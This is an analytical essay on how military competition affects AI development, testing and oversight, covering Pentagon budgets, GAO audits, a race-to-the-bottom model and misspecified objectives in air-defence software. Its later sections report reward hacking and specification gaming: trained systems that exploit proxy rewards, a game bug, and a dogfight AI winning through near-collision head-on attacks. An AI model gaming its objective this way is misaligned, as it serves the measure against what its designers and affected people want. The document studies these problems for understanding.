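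An order to adopt AI does not always come with the money to pay for it. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), commands buy most of their AI software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance. The war with Iran, which began in February, drained those accounts. In June, Trump ordered the military to adopt AI software, but the White House's request to Congress that month for $87.6 billion in emergency money included no dedicated funding for it. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the funding he calls for. The budget problem is still real, and it means that a war can reduce purchases of AI even as it makes commanders want more.

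The hope of winning military contracts can attract more money than the contracts themselves provide. McDonnell and Lockheed each paid half the development costs of their work on the Pilot's Associate because they thought it would help them win a much bigger order for a new fighter. Investors in defence start-ups are making a similar bet today. Lackey notes that these companies get less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending, although most of them depend on government contracts to repay their backers. Military demand therefore probably speeds up the development of what they make, such as drones and command software, by more than the Pentagon's spending on them would suggest.

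### National security as an argument

Companies also invoke rivals when they want something from the government. OpenAI has warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has complained that the West lost its ability to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. The tactic is old. Roland and Shiman write that American computer scientists in the 1980s saw Japan's Fifth Generation as both a threat and a way to get more funding. Some of Strategic Computing's supporters later concluded that the Japanese had been heading in the wrong direction.

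Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it America would lose to China. The ban never became law. Abiri argues that the belief is mistaken, partly because leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

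Abiri is persuasive about how people use this argument, but his article gives little reason to think that the argument has made AI advance faster. He maintains that good regulation does little to slow development and can even help innovation. If he is right, removing regulation does little to speed development up, and the Regulation Sacrifice mainly removes safeguards. But much of his evidence on this point comes from environmental rules. A rule requiring developers to test a model for three months before release would delay the release, regardless of how emissions rules affected carmakers.

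It is also unclear how much of this counts as military demand. A company that wants fewer rules would look for a good argument even if the military had never asked for its products. The AI Arsenal is the clearest case of security being used to justify computing capacity, but Congress has not funded it.

### Why speed rewards autonomy

Omohundro (2013) argued in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that the pressure to take people out of decisions is strongest in war. If a person must approve every new action, the system can act no faster than the person can approve.

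Missile defence shows how this works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rocket lands 40 seconds after launch. The radar needs 10 seconds to predict where it will land, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. That leaves 10 seconds to decide whether to fire, which a trained operator might manage. If the enemy fires 20 rockets at once, the same operator has half a second for each. Software can compare the expected losses for all 20 far faster, so a defence that waits for human approval will let through some rockets that an autonomous one would have stopped.

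In cyber defence, the attacker also determines how much time defenders have. An intruder's program can move from one computer to the next in moments, and if defenders need permission to disconnect a machine, they may lose several more while they wait. Once they automate the decision, the attacker has a reason to automate more of the attack, which again leaves the defenders with less time. Cyber defence therefore has no point at which it is fast enough, unlike missile defence, where better defensive software doesn't make the rocket fly any faster.

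Speed can also be a reason to give a simple system more authority without making it more intelligent. Predicting where a rocket will land, for example, takes a good radar and some physics. The speed argument is strongest in missile defence, yet most of the new money there would go to hardware. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, the Senate's draft budget for 2027 includes $32 billion for more interceptors and an additional $170 million for air and missile defence software. The additional software money is about half a percent of the amount for interceptors.

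Detecting an unfamiliar intrusion takes broader skill, so cyber defence gives developers more reason to build capable AI. But banks and hospitals also need cyber defence, and would pay for it if armies didn't. Omohundro gave high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, as a civilian example of the same pressure. He also pointed out that autonomous systems are cheaper to copy than systems that need a lot of human attention. An army that needs a pilot for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots, and a company that needs an employee to watch every software agent is limited in the same way.

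Commercial buyers have less need than armed forces for machines that keep working while someone tries to stop them. A delivery firm has little use for a drone that can navigate under jamming, recognise a camouflaged vehicle and carry on after losing contact with its operator. For a unit in Ukraine, these abilities can decide whether a drone hits its target. The Pentagon's AI research has mostly gone into autonomy for unmanned vehicles, where its funding and its needs both encourage work that companies would be slower to take up.

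### The case that commerce leads

Omohundro expected military and economic pressures, along with faster computers, to produce very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade. Companies did build general-purpose software agents, but they sold them mainly to civilians. On this view, armed forces get their most capable AI from the civilian market. Developers build a model for programmers, office workers and the general public, and the Pentagon then works out how to use it. Even Hegseth's 30-day rule counts from public release, when the model is already finished.

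Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, thinks the department has historically used too little AI and must catch up. One remedy is to put Grok, a commercial model, on its networks. Annett and Giordano believe that competition with other states pushes American forces to adopt AI faster, but they could do so even if military demand had no effect on when the next model appears.

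Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the nearest thing to an experiment. The supply-chain designation of March 2026 threatened the company's business with defence contractors as well as its own military contracts. If military demand were important to the development of general-purpose models, this should have hurt Anthropic badly. Eight months later, the company held the largest initial public offering in history by value of shares sold. The episode fits the commercial explanation much better than the military one, though it involves only one company, in a year when investors were eager to buy, and the courts gave that company some protection.

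Private spending might not always drive AI progress. IBM turned away from AI around 1960, and government money kept the field growing. If private investors lost interest again, a Pentagon that could spend $29.5 billion on computing would matter far more to the pace of progress than it does now.

### Governments that slow AI down

A government that fears its rivals also has reasons to hold AI back. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump ordered faster adoption of AI, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses advanced models in practice, although Trump's order on access to new models disclaimed any licensing requirement.

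In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it. Both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

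The two cases slow different things. Withdrawing a model keeps it from customers, but its developer can go on training the next one. The agency's request targeted the research itself, though only in one field, and the companies may not have agreed to it. In both cases the government was trying to control who has a capability. Security agencies want their own side, and no one else, to have powerful AI, so they may press for faster adoption and slower release at the same time.

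Secrecy slows military work as well. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers on the Navy's Battle Management program had no security clearance, so they could not see the real data from Pearl Harbor. They built their software with made-up data, handed over a new version twice a year and waited to hear whether it worked.

### What military demand speeds up

Military demand plausibly speeds up the development of AI that has few civilian buyers, such as systems for navigating under jamming, controlling drone swarms, recognizing military targets and planning operations. Armed forces and the investors who hope to sell to them provide much of the funding, and developers quickly learn from the war in Ukraine what works. The effect is probably largest where existing methods only need adapting, as with fleet planning in the 1980s.

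In 1965, military demand did make AI in general more capable sooner, but the claim that it does so in 2026 is weak. The military now mostly follows advances in general-purpose models instead of driving them. Its contracts are too small to determine how fast these models improve, and it is doubtful that using national security to win lighter regulation has sped up their development. The AI Arsenal might change this, but only if Congress funds it.

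The other half of the claim is that military demand leaves less time to prepare. This can be true even if the Pentagon doesn't make models arrive any earlier. If a company designs a model for civilian work and officers are using it 30 days after its release, they have a month to find out how it behaves when someone gives it a military goal.

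## Does military competition leave less care for getting goals right?

An officer who receives a new model 30 days after its release can still wait to rely on it until someone has tested it properly. Hegseth wants less of this waiting. In the January 2026 Department of War memorandum, he wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### What the sentence claims

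In AI research, alignment usually means the match between what a system does and what people want from it, so misspecification is one cause of imperfect alignment. Hegseth did not define the word. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a January 2026 speech at SpaceX in which he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and made nearly the same comparison, so by "imperfect alignment" he may have meant that some office had not yet given its approval.

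Either reading leads to less checking. In the same speech, Hegseth said that barriers in testing and contracting now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His memorandum tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth's claim about AI can be true of one system and false of another. Suppose another month of testing a drone's guidance software lowers the chance of a fatal fault from 20% to 5%, but 30 soldiers die because their units have to fight without the software. If the fault would kill 200 people, testing saves an expected 30 lives, the same number that are lost because of the delay. If the fault would only make some drones miss, and 20 people would die as a result, testing saves three and Hegseth is right. If the software commands many weapons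 and a fault would kill 2,000, testing saves 300 and he is badly wrong. Hegseth gave no figures, and he applied the claim to the whole Pentagon.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules were slowing things down, and the country ends up safer overall. He was writing about the regulation of companies, and his first condition is too strict for a war. A drone that beats enemy jamming for two months is worth having even if the enemy then catches up. The other two conditions still apply. Skipping a test gains nothing if the delay comes from a contract dispute or a shortage of parts, and the time saved has to be worth more than what the test would have found.

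### A model of the race

Even if each side makes that comparison sensibly for itself, competition can push both to take more risk than they otherwise would. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how this could happen among teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in their model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

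A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6, team B has 0.5, and their enmity is 1. If both are completely safe, A wins with a score (capability minus safety) of −0.4 to B's −0.5. B can overtake A by lowering its safety to just under 0.9, and it would much rather have an 89% chance of success than watch A succeed. A then cuts its own safety to regain the lead, and the two keep cutting until B has no precautions left. B's score is then 0.5, so A can win only if its safety is below 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster about 90%. Giving up wouldn't help A, because B would then win with no precautions.

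The 90% figure depends on full enmity. If A's safety is s and enmity is e, B can overtake A only by letting its own safety fall slightly below s − 0.1. Winning is then worth about s − 0.1 to B, and losing to A is worth s × (1 − e). These are equal when s = 0.1/e, so A can be that safe without giving B a reason to undercut it. At an enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.1 or below, A can be completely safe.

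The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Hegseth's memorandum fits poorly with this result, because it says that the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces, and in the model a bigger lead is a reason to be more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum of μ. They solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

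The first case has the simplest solution. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But one team in n would have won anyway, and for that team the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

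| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A higher μ makes the race less dangerous, because teams then differ more in skill and gain less from cutting corners. More enmity always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

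*Racing to the Precipice* finds that competing teams are safest when they don't know each other's positions. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to drop a precaution, while a team that doesn't know where its rivals are has to guess whether dropping one would matter. But in practice, better intelligence could raise or lower the risk. The paper doesn't consider mistaken beliefs. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a side that overestimates its rival may take more risk than one that knows the truth, and a side that learns it is far behind may stop competing. Accurate information about China might therefore lead American planners to take fewer risks.

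Several of the model's assumptions fit military AI poorly. The race ends when one team wins, but an army that fields a better drone can lose its advantage within months. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) partly addresses this by letting the weaker of two states catch up over time. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other.

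*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A badly specified targeting system would mostly hurt civilians and the army that used it, and the enemy might welcome the failure. If a failure by A is as good for B as winning, then in the example with full enmity, letting A win pays off for B with probability 1 − s, and overtaking A pays off with probability s − 0.1. These are equal at s = 0.55, so the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 45%. An army therefore has some protection against a race to the bottom if its carelessness mainly hurts itself, though this does not protect civilians.

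The model shows how sensible competitors could end up neglecting safety. Determining whether the Pentagon has done so requires evidence about its staff, tests and contracts.

### How carefully the Pentagon develops AI

The best public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its policy on "Responsible AI". The Pentagon set out six tenets for this policy in 2021, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. From the start, the Pentagon intended the policy to speed up adoption, because it expected soldiers to use a system sooner if they trusted it.

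GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to NPR, the projects include tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and making tactical decisions. Six of the officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. A careful team looks for risks and usually finds some, so the four teams that had found none may be more worrying, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

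The answers about requirements are more relevant to badly specified goals, because officials use requirements to state what they want a system to do. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four officials said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Those requirements could still describe the right goal, but nobody had used them to make the developers check. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would.

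By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council of officials working on responsible AI didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of the ten organisations told GAO that working with others could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

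All this shows that the Pentagon puts little effort into responsible AI, but it is weak evidence that competition is to blame. GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's memorandum. The council stopped meeting under President Biden, and officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and on managing AI risks across the government. GAO also warned that ten projects can't represent the whole Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February and probably had more.

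Two later decisions connect speed with care more closely by giving one official oversight of both. In August 2025 the Pentagon put its AI office under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The AI office includes the Responsible AI Division, which promotes careful development. Hegseth then made the same undersecretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules for the sake of speed.

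In the speech that Lopez describes, Hegseth also said that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the Pentagon uses securely and lawfully. A lawfully used system that truthfully reports a bad proxy could meet this definition.

### Cuts to weapons testing

The Pentagon's independent test office shows more clearly how checking has been reduced for the sake of speed. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed forces' tests of new weapons under realistic conditions. These tests can catch faults that engineers miss when they only check a system against its written requirements. If the requirements are wrong, a system can meet all of them and still be useless to the soldiers who try it.

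On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46 people, from the 94 reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ordered it to dismiss most of its contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth gave another reason in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), where he wrote that the office's redundant functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems "rapidly and effectively".

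GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the results of the cuts. The office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025, nearly four per remaining staff member if it reached Hegseth's target. The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings.

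New weapons are also increasingly likely to come through the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, a route with less oversight that skips some of the usual steps to field them faster. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs, but that its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 by February 2026. Some of the office's staff told GAO they worried that the armed services might use this route to avoid certain tests. Outsiders have also had less chance of noticing faults themselves since the Pentagon scrapped its public weapons testing reports in August (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

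This evidence includes no case of an AI weapon reaching soldiers with the wrong objective because of the cuts. The armed services still run their own tests, and the office's work covers ships and missiles as well as software. But the services want their weapons to pass, and the cuts weakened the Pentagon's main office whose job was to be sceptical.

### The case for speed

Delaying a weapon to test it can harm people, and this harm is easy to overlook because reports about a delay seldom mention them. By Bondar's estimates, a Ukrainian unit that waited a year for perfect navigation software would have fought that year with drones that mostly missed. The same concern for soldiers' lives can support more testing of other weapons. Warren wrote in a June 2025 letter to Hegseth that his cuts to the test office "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

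A rival's lead is dangerous too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they count being overtaken among the three main dangers of a race, along with war and losing control of AI. If the more careful side slows down, the side with worse safety might win. Team A faces this problem in the race model, where dropping out makes a disaster certain.

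Hegseth's best argument is that soldiers find faults faster than testers do. His memorandum calls for putting AI in operators' hands, "gathering feedback within days not years", and updating it before the enemy can adapt. Testers can find only the problems their test site contains, which is why software for DARPA's self-driving scout could fail at a parking lot. Drones in Ukraine change within weeks, so a year of testing could end with approval for a weapon the enemy has already learned to jam.

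This way of learning works when people can see a failure, survive it and fix the cause. A drone that flies into a tree meets all three conditions. Software that ranks people as targets may not, because a list that puts a displaced family too high looks much like any other list. If an analyst approves the strike and nobody investigates who died, the strike will go into the software's records as a success. Measures of how often people use the software and how quickly they act on its rankings may also look excellent.

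Learning from use also requires people to monitor the system and record what went wrong. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring, and the test office lost half the staff who might have kept the records. Hegseth's plan would be stronger if he had expanded both monitoring and the test office's staff.

Speed and testing needn't conflict as much as he implies. GAO separately urged the Pentagon to involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds, and get continuing advice from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

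### Can rivals slow down together?

An agreement to slow down would remove the excuse for skimping on safety, provided both sides wanted it. In the race model, whether they do depends on the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain if they could bind themselves to complete safety. Team A could expect 1 instead of 0.2, and team B 0.5 instead of 0.1. At full enmity, B gets nothing either way and has no reason to sign. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which would be hard for the American and Chinese armed forces to do.

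Recent arguments about slowing down mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt, that winning may be worth less than supporters of racing think, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race as well. The paper therefore rejects the supporters' view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If the paper is right, a country that sees its rival holding back should hold back too.

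*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. They would only need to fear the result of a race more than they want to win it, so they wouldn't have to trust each other's intentions very much.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Economists usually expect investors to wait when results are very uncertain and mistakes are costly. But if the winner gains a large advantage, the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive, and in the paper's model the players race however large the catastrophe might be. If a country is sure its rival will go ahead, for example, a shared catastrophe would reach it anyway, so holding back gives it little protection and means giving up the chance to win.

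The two sides disagree mainly about whether restraint by one country would change what the other does. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American haste could start the race it is supposed to win. China's plans for "intelligent warfare" don't contradict this, since an army can want smarter drones without its government trying to build a superintelligence.

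Even willing governments would find it hard to check on each other. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. They worry that rivals could misjudge the balance of power and go to war. The same difficulty would also weaken an agreement, since a country could break it unnoticed or be suspected of cheating even while keeping it. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety on its own and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

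Promises about particular uses of AI may be easier to make than promises about its overall pace. Several countries have promised that people will keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, the case that worried Wiener. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise under pressure. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they think weaker states falling behind their rivals might be tempted to do the same.

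## How does a military aim become something a machine can maximise?

Even with plenty of time, developers would have to decide what a military system should pursue. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, call a military system aligned if its objectives, behaviour and outputs fit the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom to use force) that commanders set. This definition assumes that commanders have expressed all of these in a form developers can use. But officers write orders for people who share much of their background and can fill in what the orders leave out. Much of this shared understanding is lost when developers turn an order into a number for a machine to maximise.

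### From a purpose to a number

Suppose a government wants to keep a border province inhabited and under its control until a hostile neighbour agrees to a ceasefire. It gives the job to a general, who writes a *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should leave behind. The general's intent is to keep the province's airbase open and its towns fit to live in until reinforcements arrive. The general's staff then gives an air-defence battery the task of protecting the airbase and the nearest town from missiles. Finally, someone types values for the airbase and the town into the battery's software.

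The general's statement no longer mentions the ceasefire, so it gives no guidance on what to do if talks begin next week. The battery's task leaves out why the town matters. A human officer who has read the general's intent can supply the reason. If the townspeople have moved to a camp ten miles away, the officer will realise that the point was to protect them and will ask to move the launchers, but software that has only the task will go on defending the empty town.

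Turning the task into numbers also removes its vagueness. "Protect the airbase and the town" leaves open how many houses a runway is worth, and a general may prefer never to put that in writing. But software that has to choose which of two incoming missiles to intercept needs relative values for the runway and the houses. If nobody chooses these values deliberately, the software will use whatever defaults are in the database.

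### Sharing out interceptors

Operations researchers call the battery's decision the *weapon-target assignment problem*. In its standard form, the software has to

minimise Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

In this formula, j is an incoming missile, and V_j is the value of whatever that missile will destroy if it gets through. A type of interceptor is labelled i, and p_ij is the chance that one interceptor of type i destroys missile j. The software chooses x_ij, the number of interceptors of type i to fire at missile j, and can't fire more interceptors than the battery has.

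The chance that one interceptor misses is 1 − p_ij. Raising this to the power x_ij gives the chance that every interceptor of that type misses, if one miss doesn't make another more likely. The symbol Π multiplies these chances for all the types, which gives the chance that the missile gets through. Multiplying by V_j gives the expected loss from that missile, and Σ adds up these losses over all the missiles.

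Suppose the battery has two identical interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a hit. One missile is heading for the airbase, which the staff valued at 10, and another for the town, which they valued at 1 but would have valued at 6 if they had thought about it properly.

| Plan | Expected loss by the written values | Expected loss by the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Both interceptors defend the airbase | 10 × 0.04 + 1 = 1.4 | 10 × 0.04 + 6 = 6.4 |
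| One interceptor defends each | 10 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2 |
| Both interceptors defend the town | 10 + 1 × 0.04 = 10.04 | 10 + 6 × 0.04 = 10.24 |

The software sends both interceptors to defend the airbase and leaves the town undefended. By the true values, the expected loss is twice what it needed to be. A crude rule of one interceptor per missile would have led to a smaller expected loss than perfectly optimising the wrong values.

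The staff didn't need to get the 6 exactly right, though. A second interceptor for the airbase lowers the expected loss by 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while a first interceptor for the town lowers it by 0.8 times the town's value. The software therefore splits the interceptors whenever the town's value is between 2 and 50. Better interceptors would widen this range. If each had a 0.95 chance of hitting, a second one for the airbase would add so little that the software would defend the town even at a value of 1.

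Anyone can check this example by hand, but with 20 identical interceptors and ten missiles, there are about ten million ways to share them out. A bad value could then affect the plan without anyone realising it was the cause.

### Three kinds of misspecification

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts badly written rewards into three kinds. *Misweighting* means counting the right things but getting their relative importance wrong, as the staff did with the town. An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong quantity to stand for what the designers want. A misspecification of *scope* measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

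An army that judged the battery by the number of missiles it shot down would be using the wrong measure. With two missiles in the air, this score happens to give the right plan, because firing one interceptor at each brings down an expected 1.6 missiles, while firing both at the same missile brings down only 0.96. Now suppose the enemy adds a slow drone heading for an empty field, and an interceptor has a 0.95 chance of hitting it. Firing at the drone and one missile gives an expected 1.75 hits, so the software doesn't fire at the other missile. If that missile is the one heading for the town, the expected loss is 8 instead of 3.2.

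The assignment formula itself is too narrow. It covers a single attack and gives no value to unfired interceptors. Firing one more always lowers the expected loss at least slightly, so the plan that scores best is to fire everything, even if a larger attack is likely the next morning. The formula also leaves out wreckage that falls on a village outside the defended area.

Pan and colleagues tested nine badly written rewards in four simulations, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses and *Riverraid*, an Atari game about a warplane. They trained systems on each reward, made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and measured how well the systems served the true goal. The larger networks did worse on the true goal in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

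Only one of the four misweightings did harm, while three of the four wrong quantities did, as did the single case of narrow scope. This fits the missile example, where any value for the town from 2 to 50 gave the right plan. But the researchers made up all nine rewards, so the results can't show how common each problem is in practice.

One of the traffic cases shows how a sudden drop happens. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people on the ramp stuck.

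In *Riverraid*, rewarding the wrong quantity was harmless. The researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the larger networks also earned more points in the ordinary game, though some of the systems found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a routine check might have found nothing wrong. This is a problem for an army that replaces its models within 30 days of each release, because good behaviour from last month's model is only weak evidence that a more capable model with the same objective will also behave well.

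In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result about objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. Under their conditions, a capable enough system with such a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces good results.

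The proof covers systems that model their surroundings very accurately and can choose from a huge range of strategies. The battery's software can only choose where to send two interceptors, so the worst it can do is lose both the airbase and the town. The result is more relevant to software that plans a whole campaign.

### Teaching software to dogfight

The assignment formula scores a single decision, whereas a fighter pilot makes many every second. In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight AI systems flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner, built by the Maryland company Heron Systems, turned straight toward its opponent, fired its gun head-on and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. It scored 213 kills against other programs and lost its own aircraft 16 times, then won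 all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, who never fired a shot.

Human pilots aren't normally allowed to practise this. In training they have to stay at least 500 feet apart and avoid facing each other directly. The distance prevents accidents, but it also reflects a danger in real combat, where a pilot who blows up an enemy at close range may fly into the debris.

The contest's scoring helps to explain Heron's tactics. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and their own entry for Lockheed Martin, which came second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was in a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

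(3000 − d) / 2500

The damage therefore rose from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. The rules as described deducted no points for a near miss, and the fight ended when one side ran out of health, so the winner never had to fly through wreckage. The programs also received their opponent's exact position, speed and health, which a real pilot would not have.

Lockheed's team could not train its program on this score alone, because an untrained program might never get an opponent into the cone by chance. They added rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent and closing in, and penalties for flying too low or being in the opponent's sights. They trained three flying styles separately, along with a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

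One style earned a reward for sitting behind its opponent. The other two instead earned a reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Pope and colleagues attribute these attacks to the new reward, which took no account of which way the opponent was facing. But the two styles also had no reward for closing in from behind and no penalty for getting too close, and they trained from different starting positions.

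The added rewards and penalties also seem to have helped the program win. One late version of the selector earned rewards only for hitting the opponent and avoiding hits, which is close to the contest's own score. In 300 test fights, it had 91 more wins than losses. Two versions with the same flying styles and extra reward terms for aim and altitude won by margins of 119 and 126, though they also trained from a somewhat different mix of starting positions. So even designers who know exactly how a contest is scored may have good reason to train on proxies for the score.

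Reward functions are also easy to get wrong on paper. The published formula for penalising the program when it is in the enemy's sights has two minus signs that cancel out, so as written it rewards the program for being there. The mistake is presumably in the paper and not in the software, since the program was good at avoiding fire.

Whether Heron's head-on attack was a mistake depends on what DARPA wanted. Training rules exist to keep pilots alive while they practise. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) makes its training rules mandatory, but adds that this "does not preclude sound aircrew judgement" in situations the rules don't clearly define. A commander with plenty of cheap drones might trade one for an enemy fighter. If the aircraft carried a pilot, the same tactic would look like specification gaming, because it scores well by accepting a danger that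 the score doesn't measure.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next put AI into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. According to The Washington Times (2024), DARPA acknowledged that the AI that had beaten the human pilot in the simulator had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, which it had to do in real flights. The agents learned by fighting "billions" of simulated engagements under various rules of engagement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

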